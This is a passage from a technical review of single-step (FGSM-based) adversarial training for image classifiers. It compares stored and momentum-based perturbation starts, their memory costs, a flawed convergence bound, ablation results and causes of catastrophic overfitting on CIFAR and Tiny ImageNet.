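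During label flipping, Γ becomes negative if the network classifies more attacked images than clean ones correctly. The method then subtracts the new sign, so the next initialisation may move against the current gradient. This reversal might help, because FGSM's step is lowering the loss on many images at that point, but it does not seem to be the purpose of the weight.

### What random shifts and flips do to the stored history

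FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP assume that an image is the same in every epoch. But training normally alters images at random to add variety, for example by shifting them a few pixels or flipping them left to right. A perturbation computed for a car facing left may then be applied when the car faces right.

Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, argue that altering the image changes what the stored perturbation is. After a shift of even one pixel, the new gradient no longer belongs to the original image. The method therefore accumulates gradient signs from many altered copies, which produces a universal perturbation, one that works on a whole group of inputs (here, one image and its altered copies).

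In tests on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, FGSM and PGD perturbations often fooled the network on the images they were computed for, but much less often on altered copies of those images. The perturbations stored by FGSM-MEP fooled it about equally often on both, and on the copies they fooled it more often than the FGSM and PGD perturbations did. The researchers also computed and stored perturbations for test images during training, without training the network on those images, and found the same pattern.

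ATTA is instead designed to keep each perturbation aligned with its image. This should make the starting point stronger for that image, but it requires extra bookkeeping. Neither approach is obviously better for training, because the starting point only has to be good enough for the next FGSM step to find a useful example.

If the stored perturbations are universal, there is less reason to keep a separate one for every image. Pan and colleagues tried a single perturbation for the whole dataset, one for each class, and a small set from which an additional network selects one based on the image's features. For the small set, they used 50 perturbations for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 300 for Tiny ImageNet. They kept the momentum update with μ = 0.3.

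### Averaging perturbations from batch to batch

Gui and colleagues also avoid storing anything for individual images. Their batch-momentum initialisation resembles FGSM-BP, but it passes on a moving average of perturbations instead of only the latest one. If $\bar\delta_{k-1}$ is the average after the previous batch, the update is

$$\delta_k = \mathrm{Clip}\left(\bar\delta_{k-1} + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k + \bar\delta_{k-1}, y))\right)$$

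$$\bar\delta_k = \beta \cdot \bar\delta_{k-1} + (1 - \beta) \cdot \delta_k$$

The network trains on $\delta_k$, and the next batch starts from $\bar\delta_k$. The factor β lies between 0 and 1. At β = 0 the method is FGSM-BP with step size ε.

The average is never reduced to a sign, so earlier perturbations have some influence on the next start for every β above 0. Suppose β = 0.5 and one pixel position starts at zero, with gradient signs of +, +, − and − over four batches. The average after each batch is then 0.5ε, 0.75ε, 0.25ε and −0.25ε. FGSM-BP with the same step size would give ε, ε, 0 and −ε. When the gradients disagree, averaging keeps the start closer to zero.

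Since each batch brings new images, the parts of a perturbation that suit only one image tend to cancel in the average. The parts that many images share are likely to remain, which makes the average another universal perturbation. Gui and colleagues attribute the method's benefit to more diverse examples. Averaging makes successive starting points more alike, so that explanation is not obvious from the formula.

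### How much memory does the history need?

Keeping a perturbation for every image requires an array as large as the whole training set. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, the 50,000 training images need

$$50{,}000 \times 3{,}072 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 0.6 \text{ GB}$$

An ImageNet image at the usual 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and there are about 1.28 million training images, so the total rises to about 770 GB. FGSM-EP keeps one such array. FGSM-MEP keeps two, one for the initialisations and one for the accumulated gradients. The methods that pass perturbations from batch to batch need only enough space for one batch, here with 128 images:

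| Training set | FGSM-EP | FGSM-MEP | FGSM-BP or batch momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 GB | 1.2 GB | 1.6 MB |
| Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) | 4.9 GB | 9.8 GB | 6.3 MB |
| ImageNet (224 × 224 pixels) | 770 GB | 1,540 GB | 77 MB |

These requirements explain why Jia and colleagues ran only FGSM-BP on ImageNet in 2022. Gui and colleagues likewise object that FGSM-MEP must keep data for the entire training set in GPU memory. The 50 shared perturbations that Pan and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 take up 0.6 MB, a thousandth of what FGSM-EP needs, although adding momentum doubles this storage too.

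A trainer could keep the arrays in ordinary memory or on disk and load only the part needed for the current batch, which would take extra time but no extra gradient computations. Storing each number in one byte would reduce 770 GB to about 190 GB, with some rounding error. At μ = 0.3, the trainer could also delete the second array, because the accumulated gradient hardly ever affects the next initialisation.

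### Does the theory show that stored starts are better?

Jia and colleagues offer a proposition in support of their initialisations. It states that if the step size α is at most ε, the expected L2 norm of the resulting perturbation satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2 \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image. They compare this with $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, which they cite as the bound for random starts, and conclude that a stored start brings the attack to a local optimum faster.

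The bound cannot be right for the attack they use. A perturbation at a corner of the budget has an L2 norm of $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, which is $d$ times the bound. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, the corner has a norm of 443, while the bound is 0.14. Even changing one colour value of one pixel by 8 gives a norm of 8, about 55 times the bound.

The average also cannot be that small in practice. When the step size is near ε, a perturbation value that is close to zero before a gradient-sign step cannot be close to zero after it. FGSM-EP starts each epoch from the perturbation produced by the previous epoch's step, so the bound could not hold in two consecutive epochs.

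The proof in the supplementary material contains several errors. It bounds the square of each entry by $\varepsilon^2/d$, although the method's clipping allows it to reach $\varepsilon^2$. It also loses a factor of $d$ when adding the squares. The sum of $d$ squares of at most $\varepsilon^2/d$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$, so even with the false limit the bound on the norm would be $\varepsilon$, not $\varepsilon/\sqrt{d}$. The proof also treats the stored initialisation as uniformly distributed between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, as random noise would be, so the argument doesn't rely on any property specific to a perturbation from an earlier epoch.

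The figure for random starts is also an unfair comparison. Uniform noise between −ε and ε has a mean square of $\varepsilon^2/3$ per value, so its typical length is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/3}$ before FGSM takes its step. After the usual step of 1.25ε, the perturbation's length is about $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$, assuming that the gradient's sign doesn't depend on the noise.

A smaller perturbation would not show faster convergence, although Jia and colleagues reason that its norm, like a gradient's, measures how close the attack is to an optimum. An attack that raises the loss under an L-infinity budget usually pushes many of the perturbation's values to the limit of that budget. Perturbations that count as well converged under the measure from Wang, Ma and colleagues are also typically large.

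## How much of the robustness gain comes from the accumulated history?

The accumulated history probably accounts for about one percentage point of the robustness gain, and possibly none of it. FGSM-MEP made single-step training roughly as robust as multi-step training on CIFAR-10, but most of its gain came from a penalty in its training loss that also works with a random start. The evidence for momentum itself comes mainly from single training runs, and the method's equations imply that momentum should have made almost no difference.

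### The headline result

Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8. FGSM-MEP correctly classified 49.00% of test images under AutoAttack after 73 minutes of training, while training on ten-step PGD examples reached 48.68% after 265 minutes. Both accuracies are for the saved version of each network that did best against ten-step PGD. After the last epoch, the accuracies were 49.00% and 48.93%.

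A lead of 0.32 points is 32 images in a test set of 10,000, so the main benefit is speed. FGSM-MEP matched PGD training in little more than a quarter of the time. NuAT, an earlier single-step method with a random start and a different penalty, achieved something similar, reaching 49.09% in the same comparison, though it took 104 minutes.

FGSM-MEP also has an advantage in this comparison because its loss penalises changes in the network's output, while the loss in ordinary PGD training does not. TRADES is a multi-step method with a similar penalty. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, measured 49.47% for TRADES, 48.77% for PGD training and 48.23% for FGSM-MEP.

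### Separating the penalty from the history

Jia and colleagues also trained with each type of start with and without the penalty. These are the results at the best checkpoint:

| Start | Clean, no penalty | AutoAttack, no penalty | Clean, with penalty | AutoAttack, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 73.81% | 37.07% | 84.41% | 46.80% |
| Previous batch (FGSM-BP) | 86.51% | 43.30% | 83.15% | 47.47% |
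| Previous epoch (FGSM-EP) | 85.97% | 43.39% | 82.75% | 47.94% |
| Previous epoch with momentum (FGSM-MEP) | 86.33% | 43.99% | 81.72% | 49.00% |

The penalty added 4.2 points to FGSM-BP, 4.6 to FGSM-EP and 5.0 to FGSM-MEP. Adding momentum to FGSM-EP gained 0.6 points without the penalty and 1.1 with it.

The random start gained most from the penalty, nearly 10 points. Without the penalty, the network collapsed and ended training with an AutoAttack accuracy of zero. Adding the penalty prevented the collapse, and the last epoch was as good as the best checkpoint. Stored perturbations are therefore not necessary to prevent catastrophic overfitting in this setting.

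From the plain random start to the full method, robust accuracy rose by 11.9 points. How much of that rise each part explains depends on the order in which they are added:

| Order of adding the parts | Penalty | Stored perturbation | Momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty first | 9.7 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Penalty last | 5.0 | 6.3 | 0.6 |

The stored perturbation appears valuable only when it is added before the penalty, because whichever is added first prevents the collapse and is credited with the resulting gain. Momentum contributes little in either order, between 5% and 9% of the total robustness gain.

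The 37.07% baseline is also unusually weak. The random-start run collapsed at about epoch 74, so its best checkpoint must come from before the learning rate dropped at epochs 100 and 105. Networks usually improve considerably after such drops, and all the runs that didn't collapse benefited from them.

Momentum also helped on the other datasets, where Jia and colleagues always used the penalty with stored starts. On CIFAR-100, it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 24.39% to 25.67% at the best checkpoint. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain was 2.2 points at the best checkpoint but only 0.6 after the last epoch. The 2.2-point gain is doubtful because the published best-checkpoint results for FGSM-EP and FGSM-BP are identical under every attack, which suggests a copying error.

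### What the gain costs in clean accuracy

The penalty lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points for FGSM-BP, 3.2 for FGSM-EP and 4.6 for FGSM-MEP. In adversarial training, a method can often gain robustness simply by giving up some clean accuracy.

That may explain part of momentum's advantage. Without the penalty, FGSM-MEP was slightly more accurate than FGSM-EP on both clean and attacked images. With the penalty, its robust accuracy was 1.1 points higher and its clean accuracy 1.0 point lower. Compared with the random start plus penalty, its robust accuracy was 2.2 points higher and its clean accuracy 2.7 points lower.

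All these runs used the same penalty weight, but its effect may vary with the start because the distance between the two points that the penalty compares depends on the start. A fairer test would tune the weight separately for each start and compare robust accuracy at equal clean accuracy.

### Can a random start do as well?

Jia, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW*, compared more than ten single-step methods and chose a random start for their own method. With a suitable step size, random starts did not collapse even without a penalty. The best random start moves every pixel value up or down by ε/2 at random before the FGSM step. Its final accuracy under AutoAttack was 42.37%, compared with 42.84% for a start from the previous epoch and 43.26% for one with momentum. Training took 51 minutes with all three, but the stored starts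 needed more memory.

The whole history adds 0.9 points over this stronger baseline, and about half of that gain comes from momentum. However, the two figures for stored starts exactly match the 2022 last-epoch results for FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP, so the team probably reused those results and they add no new evidence.

A better start can matter much more than this. In the same comparison, training with a start produced by a second neural network reached 47.91% without a penalty. That network takes the loss gradient at the clean image as input, so the method uses information from two gradients per training example, much as two-step PGD does. Training took 83 minutes.

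For their own method, LAW, Jia, Chen and colleagues combined the random start with a new penalty:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\|\delta - u\|_2^2}\left(\|f_\theta(x+\delta) - f_\theta(x+u)\|_2^2 + \|h_\theta(x+\delta) - h_\theta(x+u)\|_2^2\right)$$

Here $u$ is the random start, $\delta$ is the perturbation after the FGSM step, $f_\theta$ is the network's output and $h_\theta$ denotes its internal features. Dividing by the squared distance makes this penalize how fast the output and features change, rather than their total change.

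With the same random start throughout, changing the penalty made a larger difference than momentum did in the 2022 ablation. Two earlier penalties gave 45.74% and 47.06% robust accuracy when used only in the weight update, and the new one gave 48.05%. FGSM-MEP with its own penalty was 0.95 points higher, but its clean accuracy was 1.25 points lower. This trade-off is close to the one between the random start and FGSM-MEP in the 2022 ablation.

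The full LAW method adds Cutout, which hides a random square of each training image, and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights but leaves out updates made on weak adversarial examples. LAW reached 49.22% in 81 minutes, slightly above FGSM-MEP's 49.00%. When Jia, Chen and colleagues added the same weight averaging to FGSM-MEP, it reached 49.56% after the last epoch, compared with 48.80% for LAW without Cutout. FGSM-MEP therefore still led by about 0.8 points, again with lower clean accuracy (81.0% against 82.6%).

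With a shorter, 30-epoch schedule, LAW scored 46.93% and FGSM-MEP scored 46.65%. LAW evidently gets about the same result without storing perturbations, which supports using a random start when memory is scarce.

### A replication in which FGSM-EP collapsed

The most striking evidence for momentum comes from Wang and colleagues, who again compared the methods on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. FGSM-MEP scored 48.23% under AutoAttack at both the best checkpoint and the last epoch, while FGSM-EP fell from 45.66% to 25.16%. Between those two points, FGSM-EP's accuracy rose from 65% to 74% against single-step FGSM but fell from 54% to 36% against 50-step PGD. This pattern is characteristic of catastrophic overfitting, although FGSM-EP lost only part of its robustness.

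By the end of training, FGSM-MEP, which uses momentum, was 23 points more robust than FGSM-EP, which does not. But at μ = 0.3 the printed equations give the two methods the same starting points, except where a gradient is exactly zero. In floating-point arithmetic, a whole image's gradient can be zero if the network's probability for the true class rounds to 1, but this should be rare on adversarial examples, at least before a collapse. The equations therefore do not explain why one method would collapse and the other would not.

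Chance may explain the gap between FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP in the replication. FGSM-EP finished at 46.83% in the 2022 experiments, nearly 22 points above its result in the replication, so two runs of the same method differed almost as much as the two methods did there. The random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the images, can affect whether a run collapses. Wang and colleagues found that FGSM-MEP collapsed in only some of their repeated runs on a larger network.

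The training code may also differ from the equations. Wang and colleagues mention that FGSM-MEP resets its momentum periodically, which the equations omit. If the code also replaces the stored perturbations with fresh noise at each reset, and FGSM-EP's code does not, the resets could be what prevents the collapse. Or the code may accumulate full gradients instead of only their signs. An old gradient of size 1 would then contribute 0.3 after one epoch and could outweigh a new gradient of size 0.1, so momentum would have a real effect even at μ = 0.3.

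The replication's FGSM-MEP result may also not come from a new training run. The original experiment and the replication both report a clean accuracy of 81.72%, at both the best checkpoint and the last epoch. Gui and colleagues report 81.71%, a difference of one image. Separately trained networks would rarely agree so closely, so the later teams may have tested the original network or run the original code with the same seed. FGSM-EP's best-checkpoint clean accuracy was 79.28% in the replication and 82.75% in the original, so that network was clearly new. If the FGSM-MEP networks were the same, the 0.77-point difference in their AutoAttack scores would have to come from how the teams ran the attack.

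A simple experiment would settle much of this: train both methods with the same code and seed, changing only the line that computes the next start. At μ = 0.3, the two networks should be nearly identical. Repeating the comparison at μ = 0.8, where old signs can overturn new ones, would test whether momentum helps.

### Weighting and averaging the history

FGSM-WMEP, which weights each gradient sign by the attack's current success, gives another indication of how much the history matters. In their 2023 ablation, Jia and colleagues measured its accuracy under AutoAttack as 44.92% without the penalty and 49.02% with it, compared with 43.99% and 49.00% for FGSM-MEP. The weighting thus seemed to add 0.9 points without the penalty but only 0.02 points, or two images, with it. Without the penalty, it also lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

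Weight averaging helped more. A version that gives less influence to weights trained on weak examples raised FGSM-WMEP's robust accuracy from 44.92% to 46.08% without the penalty, and from 49.02% to 49.51% with it. The same averaging with a plain random start and no penalty reached 46.63%, but clean accuracy fell to 79.4%, compared with 84.1% for FGSM-WMEP. The related averaging method in LAW reached 46.53% from a random start, with 83.6% clean accuracy. Once weight averaging prevents the collapse, the stored history offers little or no advantage.

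The gains from batch momentum, which passes a moving average of perturbations from one batch to the next, look much more impressive, but they include the benefit of preventing the collapse that the baseline suffered. Gui and colleagues report that batch momentum raised accuracy under ten-step PGD from 41.7% to 53.8% at the best checkpoint, and from 14.6% to 53.7% after the last epoch. Comparing it with FGSM-BP would show whether the averaging itself helps.

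In the same ablation, accuracy fell from 53.8% to 51.0% when Gui and colleagues added a penalty on output changes to batch momentum, which is puzzling because penalties raised accuracy in the other ablations. The 53.8% is also 7 points above what Jia, Chen and colleagues got under the same attack with a random start and no penalty. Either batch momentum is far better than other starts, or the training runs differed in some other way. Varying the averaging factor in their full method made little difference, which suggests the exact length of the memory is unimportant.

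Another problem is that the ablation relies on PGD, which can overstate an improvement. In the 2022 experiments, the penalty raised FGSM-MEP's accuracy by 7.5 points under 50-step PGD but by only 5.0 under AutoAttack.

### Results from repeated runs

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes a table of benchmark results with a spread for each method. On one of the table's two hardest tests, these were the figures for FGSM-PGI, the family name for the methods with stored starts, and for the universal perturbations proposed by Pan and colleagues:

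| Start | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72 ± 0.63% | 49.89 ± 0.08% |
| Universal perturbations chosen by image features | 80.64 ± 1.28% | 49.73 ± 0.12% |
| One universal perturbation per class | 80.76 ± 2.10% | 49.55 ± 0.22% |
| One universal perturbation for the whole dataset | 80.61 ± 0.48% | 49.44 ± 0.14% |

Replacing the stored perturbations with a single one shared by every image lowered robust accuracy by less than half a point and raised clean accuracy by nearly a point. Keeping a separate history for each of 50,000 images adds very little. The table does not isolate the effect of momentum, because the universal perturbations also use it, and it compares complete methods whose losses may differ.

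In the same table, FGSM-MEP-CS scores 45.35 ± 0.81%. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes this method as blending perturbation strategies to make training converge more smoothly. It also uses the momentum start but scores 4.5 points below FGSM-PGI, so the rest of the training recipe matters far more than small differences between starts.

If runs that do not collapse typically vary by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, chance is an unlikely explanation for the 1.1-point gain from momentum in the 2022 ablation, and a difference between the code and the equations becomes more plausible. Jia, Chen and colleagues' results suggest slightly more variation. When they raised their penalty weight from 8 to 18, AutoAttack accuracy fluctuated between 48.7% and 49.2% with no clear trend.

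Collapses are much less predictable. In a control experiment from *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, training with an ordinary FGSM step collapsed on one of three seeds. Two equally fragile methods can therefore look very different if each is run only once.

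## When does accumulated history fail or do harm?

FGSM-MEP fails most clearly when a large network has to learn many classes. On CIFAR-100, it collapsed in six of ten runs with a network much larger than ResNet-18. Researchers have blamed poor gradients, perturbations that drift too far from the image, and the lack of any way to recover. Outdated gradients are another possible cause. Only the lack of a way to recover has much direct evidence behind it. Newer methods that store no perturbations do about as well as FGSM-MEP or slightly better, though most comparisons use small networks and a single budget.

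### Collapses on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet

When Wang and colleagues replicated FGSM-EP on CIFAR-10, it collapsed. They also tested FGSM-MEP on harder tasks, training WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many weights as ResNet-18, on CIFAR-100. They ran each method ten times. Plain FGSM training collapsed in every run, with or without random starts, while FGSM-MEP collapsed in six of the ten.

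History may have helped in the other four runs, but ten runs are too few to be sure. If FGSM-MEP and random starts were equally likely to collapse, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time. FGSM-MEP's penalty on output changes could also explain the difference, since it was enough to prevent a collapse with random starts on CIFAR-10.

Wang and colleagues give detailed results for one FGSM-MEP run that collapsed:

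| Attack | Accuracy, best checkpoint | Accuracy, last epoch |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 28.92% | 65.65% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 23.77% | 18.99% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 23.53% | 9.63% |
| AutoAttack | 18.34% | 1.49% |

By the end, the single-step attack used in training hardly worked any more, and the network had almost no real robustness. Testing with ten-step PGD would not have revealed most of this, because accuracy under that attack fell by less than 5 points.

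Even the best checkpoint was poor. PGD training reached 27.64% under AutoAttack with the same network, and FGSM-MEP had reached 25.67% with the smaller ResNet-18 in the original experiments. The run probably collapsed before the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, so the best checkpoint would have come from the less accurate early phase.

### What the schedule and the network size change

On Tiny ImageNet, Wang and colleagues used a cyclic learning rate, which rises to a peak (here 0.2) and then falls again. Jia and colleagues had used a stepwise schedule in 2022, with a rate of 0.1 for most of training and two sharp drops near the end. Both teams trained PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18. These are the accuracies under ten-step PGD:

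| Training method | Stepwise: best, last | Cyclic: best, last |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-MEP | 23.80%, 22.02% | 16.81%, 3.09% |
| PGD training | 20.20%, 16.12% | 15.35%, 7.05% |

PGD training also did much worse in the cyclic experiment, so the change in conditions did harm beyond its effect on the stored history. The cause was probably ordinary overfitting to the training images. Catastrophic overfitting looks unlikely because accuracy under FGSM also fell, from 19.56% to 12.94%. Ordinary overfitting may also explain some of FGSM-MEP's 14-point loss, although its final accuracy of 1.36% under 50-step PGD points to a collapse as well.

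Cyclic schedules are not always harmful. According to *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), single-step training from random starts worked only with a cyclic schedule, and only when training was short. In 2023, Jia and colleagues found that neither FGSM-MEP nor training from random starts collapsed in a 30-epoch cyclic run on CIFAR-10, though random starts had collapsed in their 110-epoch stepwise run. The length of training and the size of the learning rate may matter more than the shape of the schedule.

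Network size also cannot be the whole explanation. FGSM-MEP did not collapse on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, where it scored 25.42% under AutoAttack after the last epoch. In their 2023 experiments, Jia and colleagues also trained WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10, but they reported only the best checkpoints, which could hide a late collapse. FGSM-MEP's family of methods scored 50.11% on that network, 1.6 points below PGD training, while the two were almost level on ResNet-18. Jia and colleagues suggest that single-step attacks are worse at finding strong examples on a larger, less linear network.

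### Four proposed causes

Stored perturbations are always about an epoch old, or 391 weight updates on CIFAR-100 and 782 on Tiny ImageNet. Robustness can collapse much faster than that. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a ResNet-18 every 25 batches during plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and found that its robustness disappeared within 75 batches.

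A stored perturbation can therefore date from before the collapse began. Its age might do harm, because the perturbation no longer suits the network, or help, because it comes from a time when the attack still worked. None of these teams measured how strong FGSM-MEP's stored starts were just before a collapse, so staleness remains a conjectured cause. The accumulated signs are an unlikely cause, since at μ = 0.3 they almost never affect the start.

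Jia and colleagues conceded in 2023 that FGSM-MEP accumulates bad gradient information along with good, which they thought limited its robustness. Their evidence is indirect, because they did not check whether particular old gradients had made later adversarial examples weaker. They showed that the attack's success rate drops when single-step training collapses, and that weighting the gradient signs by this rate helped a little without the penalty but hardly at all with it.

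Gui and colleagues measured the loss of individual training examples, but only with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Under FGSM-MEP, most examples kept a loss between 1.5 and 3.0 throughout training, while random starts produced more and more weak examples until the collapse. At least in that setting, accumulated history kept the examples strong. Repeating the measurement on WideResNet-34-10 would show whether weak examples build up before FGSM-MEP collapses there.

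Wang and colleagues suggest that continued accumulation also lowers clean accuracy by moving adversarial examples further from the clean images. Clipping limits how far they can move because it keeps every pixel within the perturbation budget, and FGSM from the clean image already takes nearly every pixel to the edge of that budget. Their CIFAR-10 comparison also offers little support for this explanation, since FGSM-MEP's clean accuracy was within a point of PGD training's. Any loss is more likely due to the penalty, which lowered clean accuracy in the 2022 ablation.

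The best-supported explanation is that FGSM-MEP has no way to recover once its attack stops working. Wang and colleagues let plain FGSM training collapse on CIFAR-10 at epoch 16 and FGSM-MEP collapse on Tiny ImageNet at epoch 50, then continued training with other methods. Their own method, FGSM-PCO, restored the lost robustness in both cases, so the networks could still become robust when given better training examples.

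Pan's measurements suggest that training does not correct itself because the loss barely changes as robustness collapses. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed 69–77% of the robustness against ten-step PGD. However, Pan used plain FGSM training, and FGSM-MEP's penalty might make the loss more sensitive to the collapse.

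Under the printed equations with μ = 0.3, the next starting perturbation follows the gradient that a collapse makes unreliable. A longer memory would resist this for an epoch or two, so if the code matches the equations, FGSM-MEP may fail partly because its memory is too short.

### How FGSM-PCO mixes old and new examples

FGSM-PCO stores each image's adversarial example from the previous epoch but no accumulated signs. Let $x_{t-1}^*$ be that example and $\sigma_t$ the sign of the loss gradient there. In each epoch, the trainer does the following:

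1. Take a full FGSM step to get a new example, $x_t^* = x_{t-1}^* + \varepsilon\sigma_t$.
2. Record λ, the probability that the network gives the true class on this new example.
3. Make an amplified example with a step twice as long, $x_{t-1}^* + 2\varepsilon\sigma_t$.
4. Train on a mixture of the stored and amplified examples, with weights λ and 1 − λ.
5. Store $x_t^*$ for the next epoch.

A high λ means that the new attack has failed, so the mixture then consists mostly of the old example. Written out, the mixture is

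$$x_{\text{train}} = \lambda x_{t-1}^* + (1-\lambda)(x_{t-1}^* + 2\varepsilon\sigma_t) = x_{t-1}^* + 2(1-\lambda)\,\varepsilon\sigma_t$$

which is an ordinary gradient-sign step from the stored example, with a length that depends on the network's confidence. (The trainer must also clip the result to the budget, which the printed algorithm omits.)

The training loss has an extra term as well:

$$\beta\left(\|f_\theta(x_t^*) - f_\theta(x_{t-1}^*)\|_2^2 - \|f_\theta(x_{\text{train}}) - f_\theta(x_t^*)\|_2^2\right)$$

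with β = 10. The first part penalises a change in output between the old and new examples. Wang and colleagues say that they want the output on the mixture to agree with both, but the minus sign in the printed formula rewards a difference from the new one. If the output changes linearly along the step, the whole term equals $4\lambda(1-\lambda)$ times the first part alone:

| Confidence in the true class, λ | Step length | Strength of the penalty |
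|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8ε | 36% |
| 0.5 | ε | 100% |
| 0.9 | 0.2ε | 36% |

The short step at λ = 0.9 is the intended correction. The network trains on something close to last epoch's example, which may still fool it, rather than one that has just failed to. But the trainer stores the failed example anyway, so the old one is available for only one epoch.

### Did FGSM-PCO solve the problem?

FGSM-PCO did not collapse in any of its ten runs on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, while FGSM-MEP collapsed six times. If the two methods were equally likely to collapse, a gap this large would appear only about 1% of the time. Ten runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 26%. In the run reported in detail, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell only slightly, from 29.80% at the best checkpoint to 29.11% at the last epoch. PGD training reached 32.36% but took more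 than three times as long.

FGSM-PCO's results on other datasets are less impressive. On Tiny ImageNet, it fell from 18.17% to 14.55%, a noticeable decline but far smaller than FGSM-MEP's. On CIFAR-10, it beat FGSM-MEP by 1.2 points under ten-step PGD but scored slightly lower under AutoAttack (48.04% against 48.23%). It used about two-thirds as much memory as FGSM-MEP, presumably because it does not store accumulated signs.

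*FastAT Benchmark* tested FGSM-PCO on smaller networks, with three runs per dataset, and got much worse results. FGSM-PCO's accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.97% on CIFAR-100 and 11.24% on Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-PGI, the family that includes FGSM-MEP, reached 26.29% and 19.55% (the benchmark doesn't name the variant). FGSM-PCO's clean accuracy was higher than FGSM-PGI's, by 8 points on CIFAR-100 and 12 on Tiny ImageNet.

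On Tiny ImageNet, FGSM-PCO's accuracy under ten-step PGD was similar in the two studies, at 18.17% and 19.61%. FGSM-MEP, the stored-start method it was meant to improve on, scored 16.81% in the original comparison and 26.57% in the other study. FGSM-PCO's lead in the original comparison therefore depended on a setting in which FGSM-MEP did unusually badly.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that confidence may be a poor guide when there are very many classes, and the formulas suggest a possible reason. With 100 or 200 classes, a network under attack often gives the true class a low probability. FGSM-PCO then takes a step of nearly 2ε, and clipping leaves almost every pixel at an edge of the allowed range, wherever it started. The penalty also weakens. The benchmark's label smoothing may add to the problem by training networks to give the true class a probability of only about 60%, so λ would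 seldom get high enough to shorten the step much.

### Smoothing the training process

Mengnan Zhao and colleagues proposed a different remedy in 2023, in *Fast Adversarial Training with Smooth Convergence*. They linked collapses to abrupt changes in the training loss and added a constraint on how much the loss may differ between neighbouring epochs. The constraint works with either random or stored starts, and *FastAT Benchmark* includes both versions. These are its AutoAttack results, with the peak memory used on Tiny ImageNet:

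| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% | 4.6 GB |
| Random start, smoothed | 48.64% | 26.20% | 18.74% | 6.6 GB |
| FGSM-MEP start, smoothed | 45.35% | 24.86% | 18.23% | 21.2 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% | 18.6 GB |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% | 4.6 GB |

With smoothing, the momentum start was 0.5 to 3.3 points less robust than a random start on all three datasets, and it used three times as much memory on Tiny ImageNet. Its clean accuracy was 3 to 6 points higher, so the two versions may just trade robustness for clean accuracy to different degrees. But this comparison provides no evidence that stored history makes a network more robust once another technique has stabilised training.

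LIET, a 2025 method that removes label information during training, stores no perturbations either. It slightly outscored FGSM-PGI on each dataset, though its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 6 points lower. All these figures come from the best checkpoint and from networks with averaged weights, so they provide little evidence about collapses late in training.

### Resetting the weights instead

Pan keeps a running average of the weights instead of a history of the perturbations. Each attack begins from fresh random noise, and two penalties limit the difference between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. If accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its previous best, the trainer replaces the current weights with the average.

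In a collapse that Pan recorded, the averaged weights kept 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD while the current weights fell to 11%. But a reset has to come quickly. In one run, a threshold of 8 points triggered the reset in time, and the network finished at 50.61% under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the average already included some of the damaged weights, and the network finished at 7.94%.

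Pan reports AutoAttack accuracies of 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny ImageNet, 0.6 to 0.9 points above FGSM-PGI. The resets mattered only on CIFAR-10, where two of four runs collapsed without them. No resets occurred on the other two datasets, and the gain there came from the penalties, whose weights Pan tuned separately for each dataset. Each batch needs three forward passes instead of two, so a run takes 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7–0.8 hours for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 hours for PGD training.

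Resets do not work for every method. Plain FGSM training still ended at 38.34% because its average weights deteriorated too. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also propose repairing the weights. They liken a collapsed network to one with a hidden trigger and suggest fine-tuning it, reinitialising part of it or penalising unusually large weights.

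### Adapting the step size

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) blame the collapse on the fixed step size of FGSM training. They tested a collapsed network with FGSM steps of many lengths and found that it resisted some lengths well and others badly. It had learned to withstand perturbations of particular sizes rather than all perturbations within the budget.

SORA starts from random noise and estimates how far the loss keeps rising. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start and $g'$ the gradient after the step, which the trainer can get almost free during the weight update. The method computes

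$$v = \frac{\mathrm{sign}(g) \cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}, \qquad \alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - v}$$

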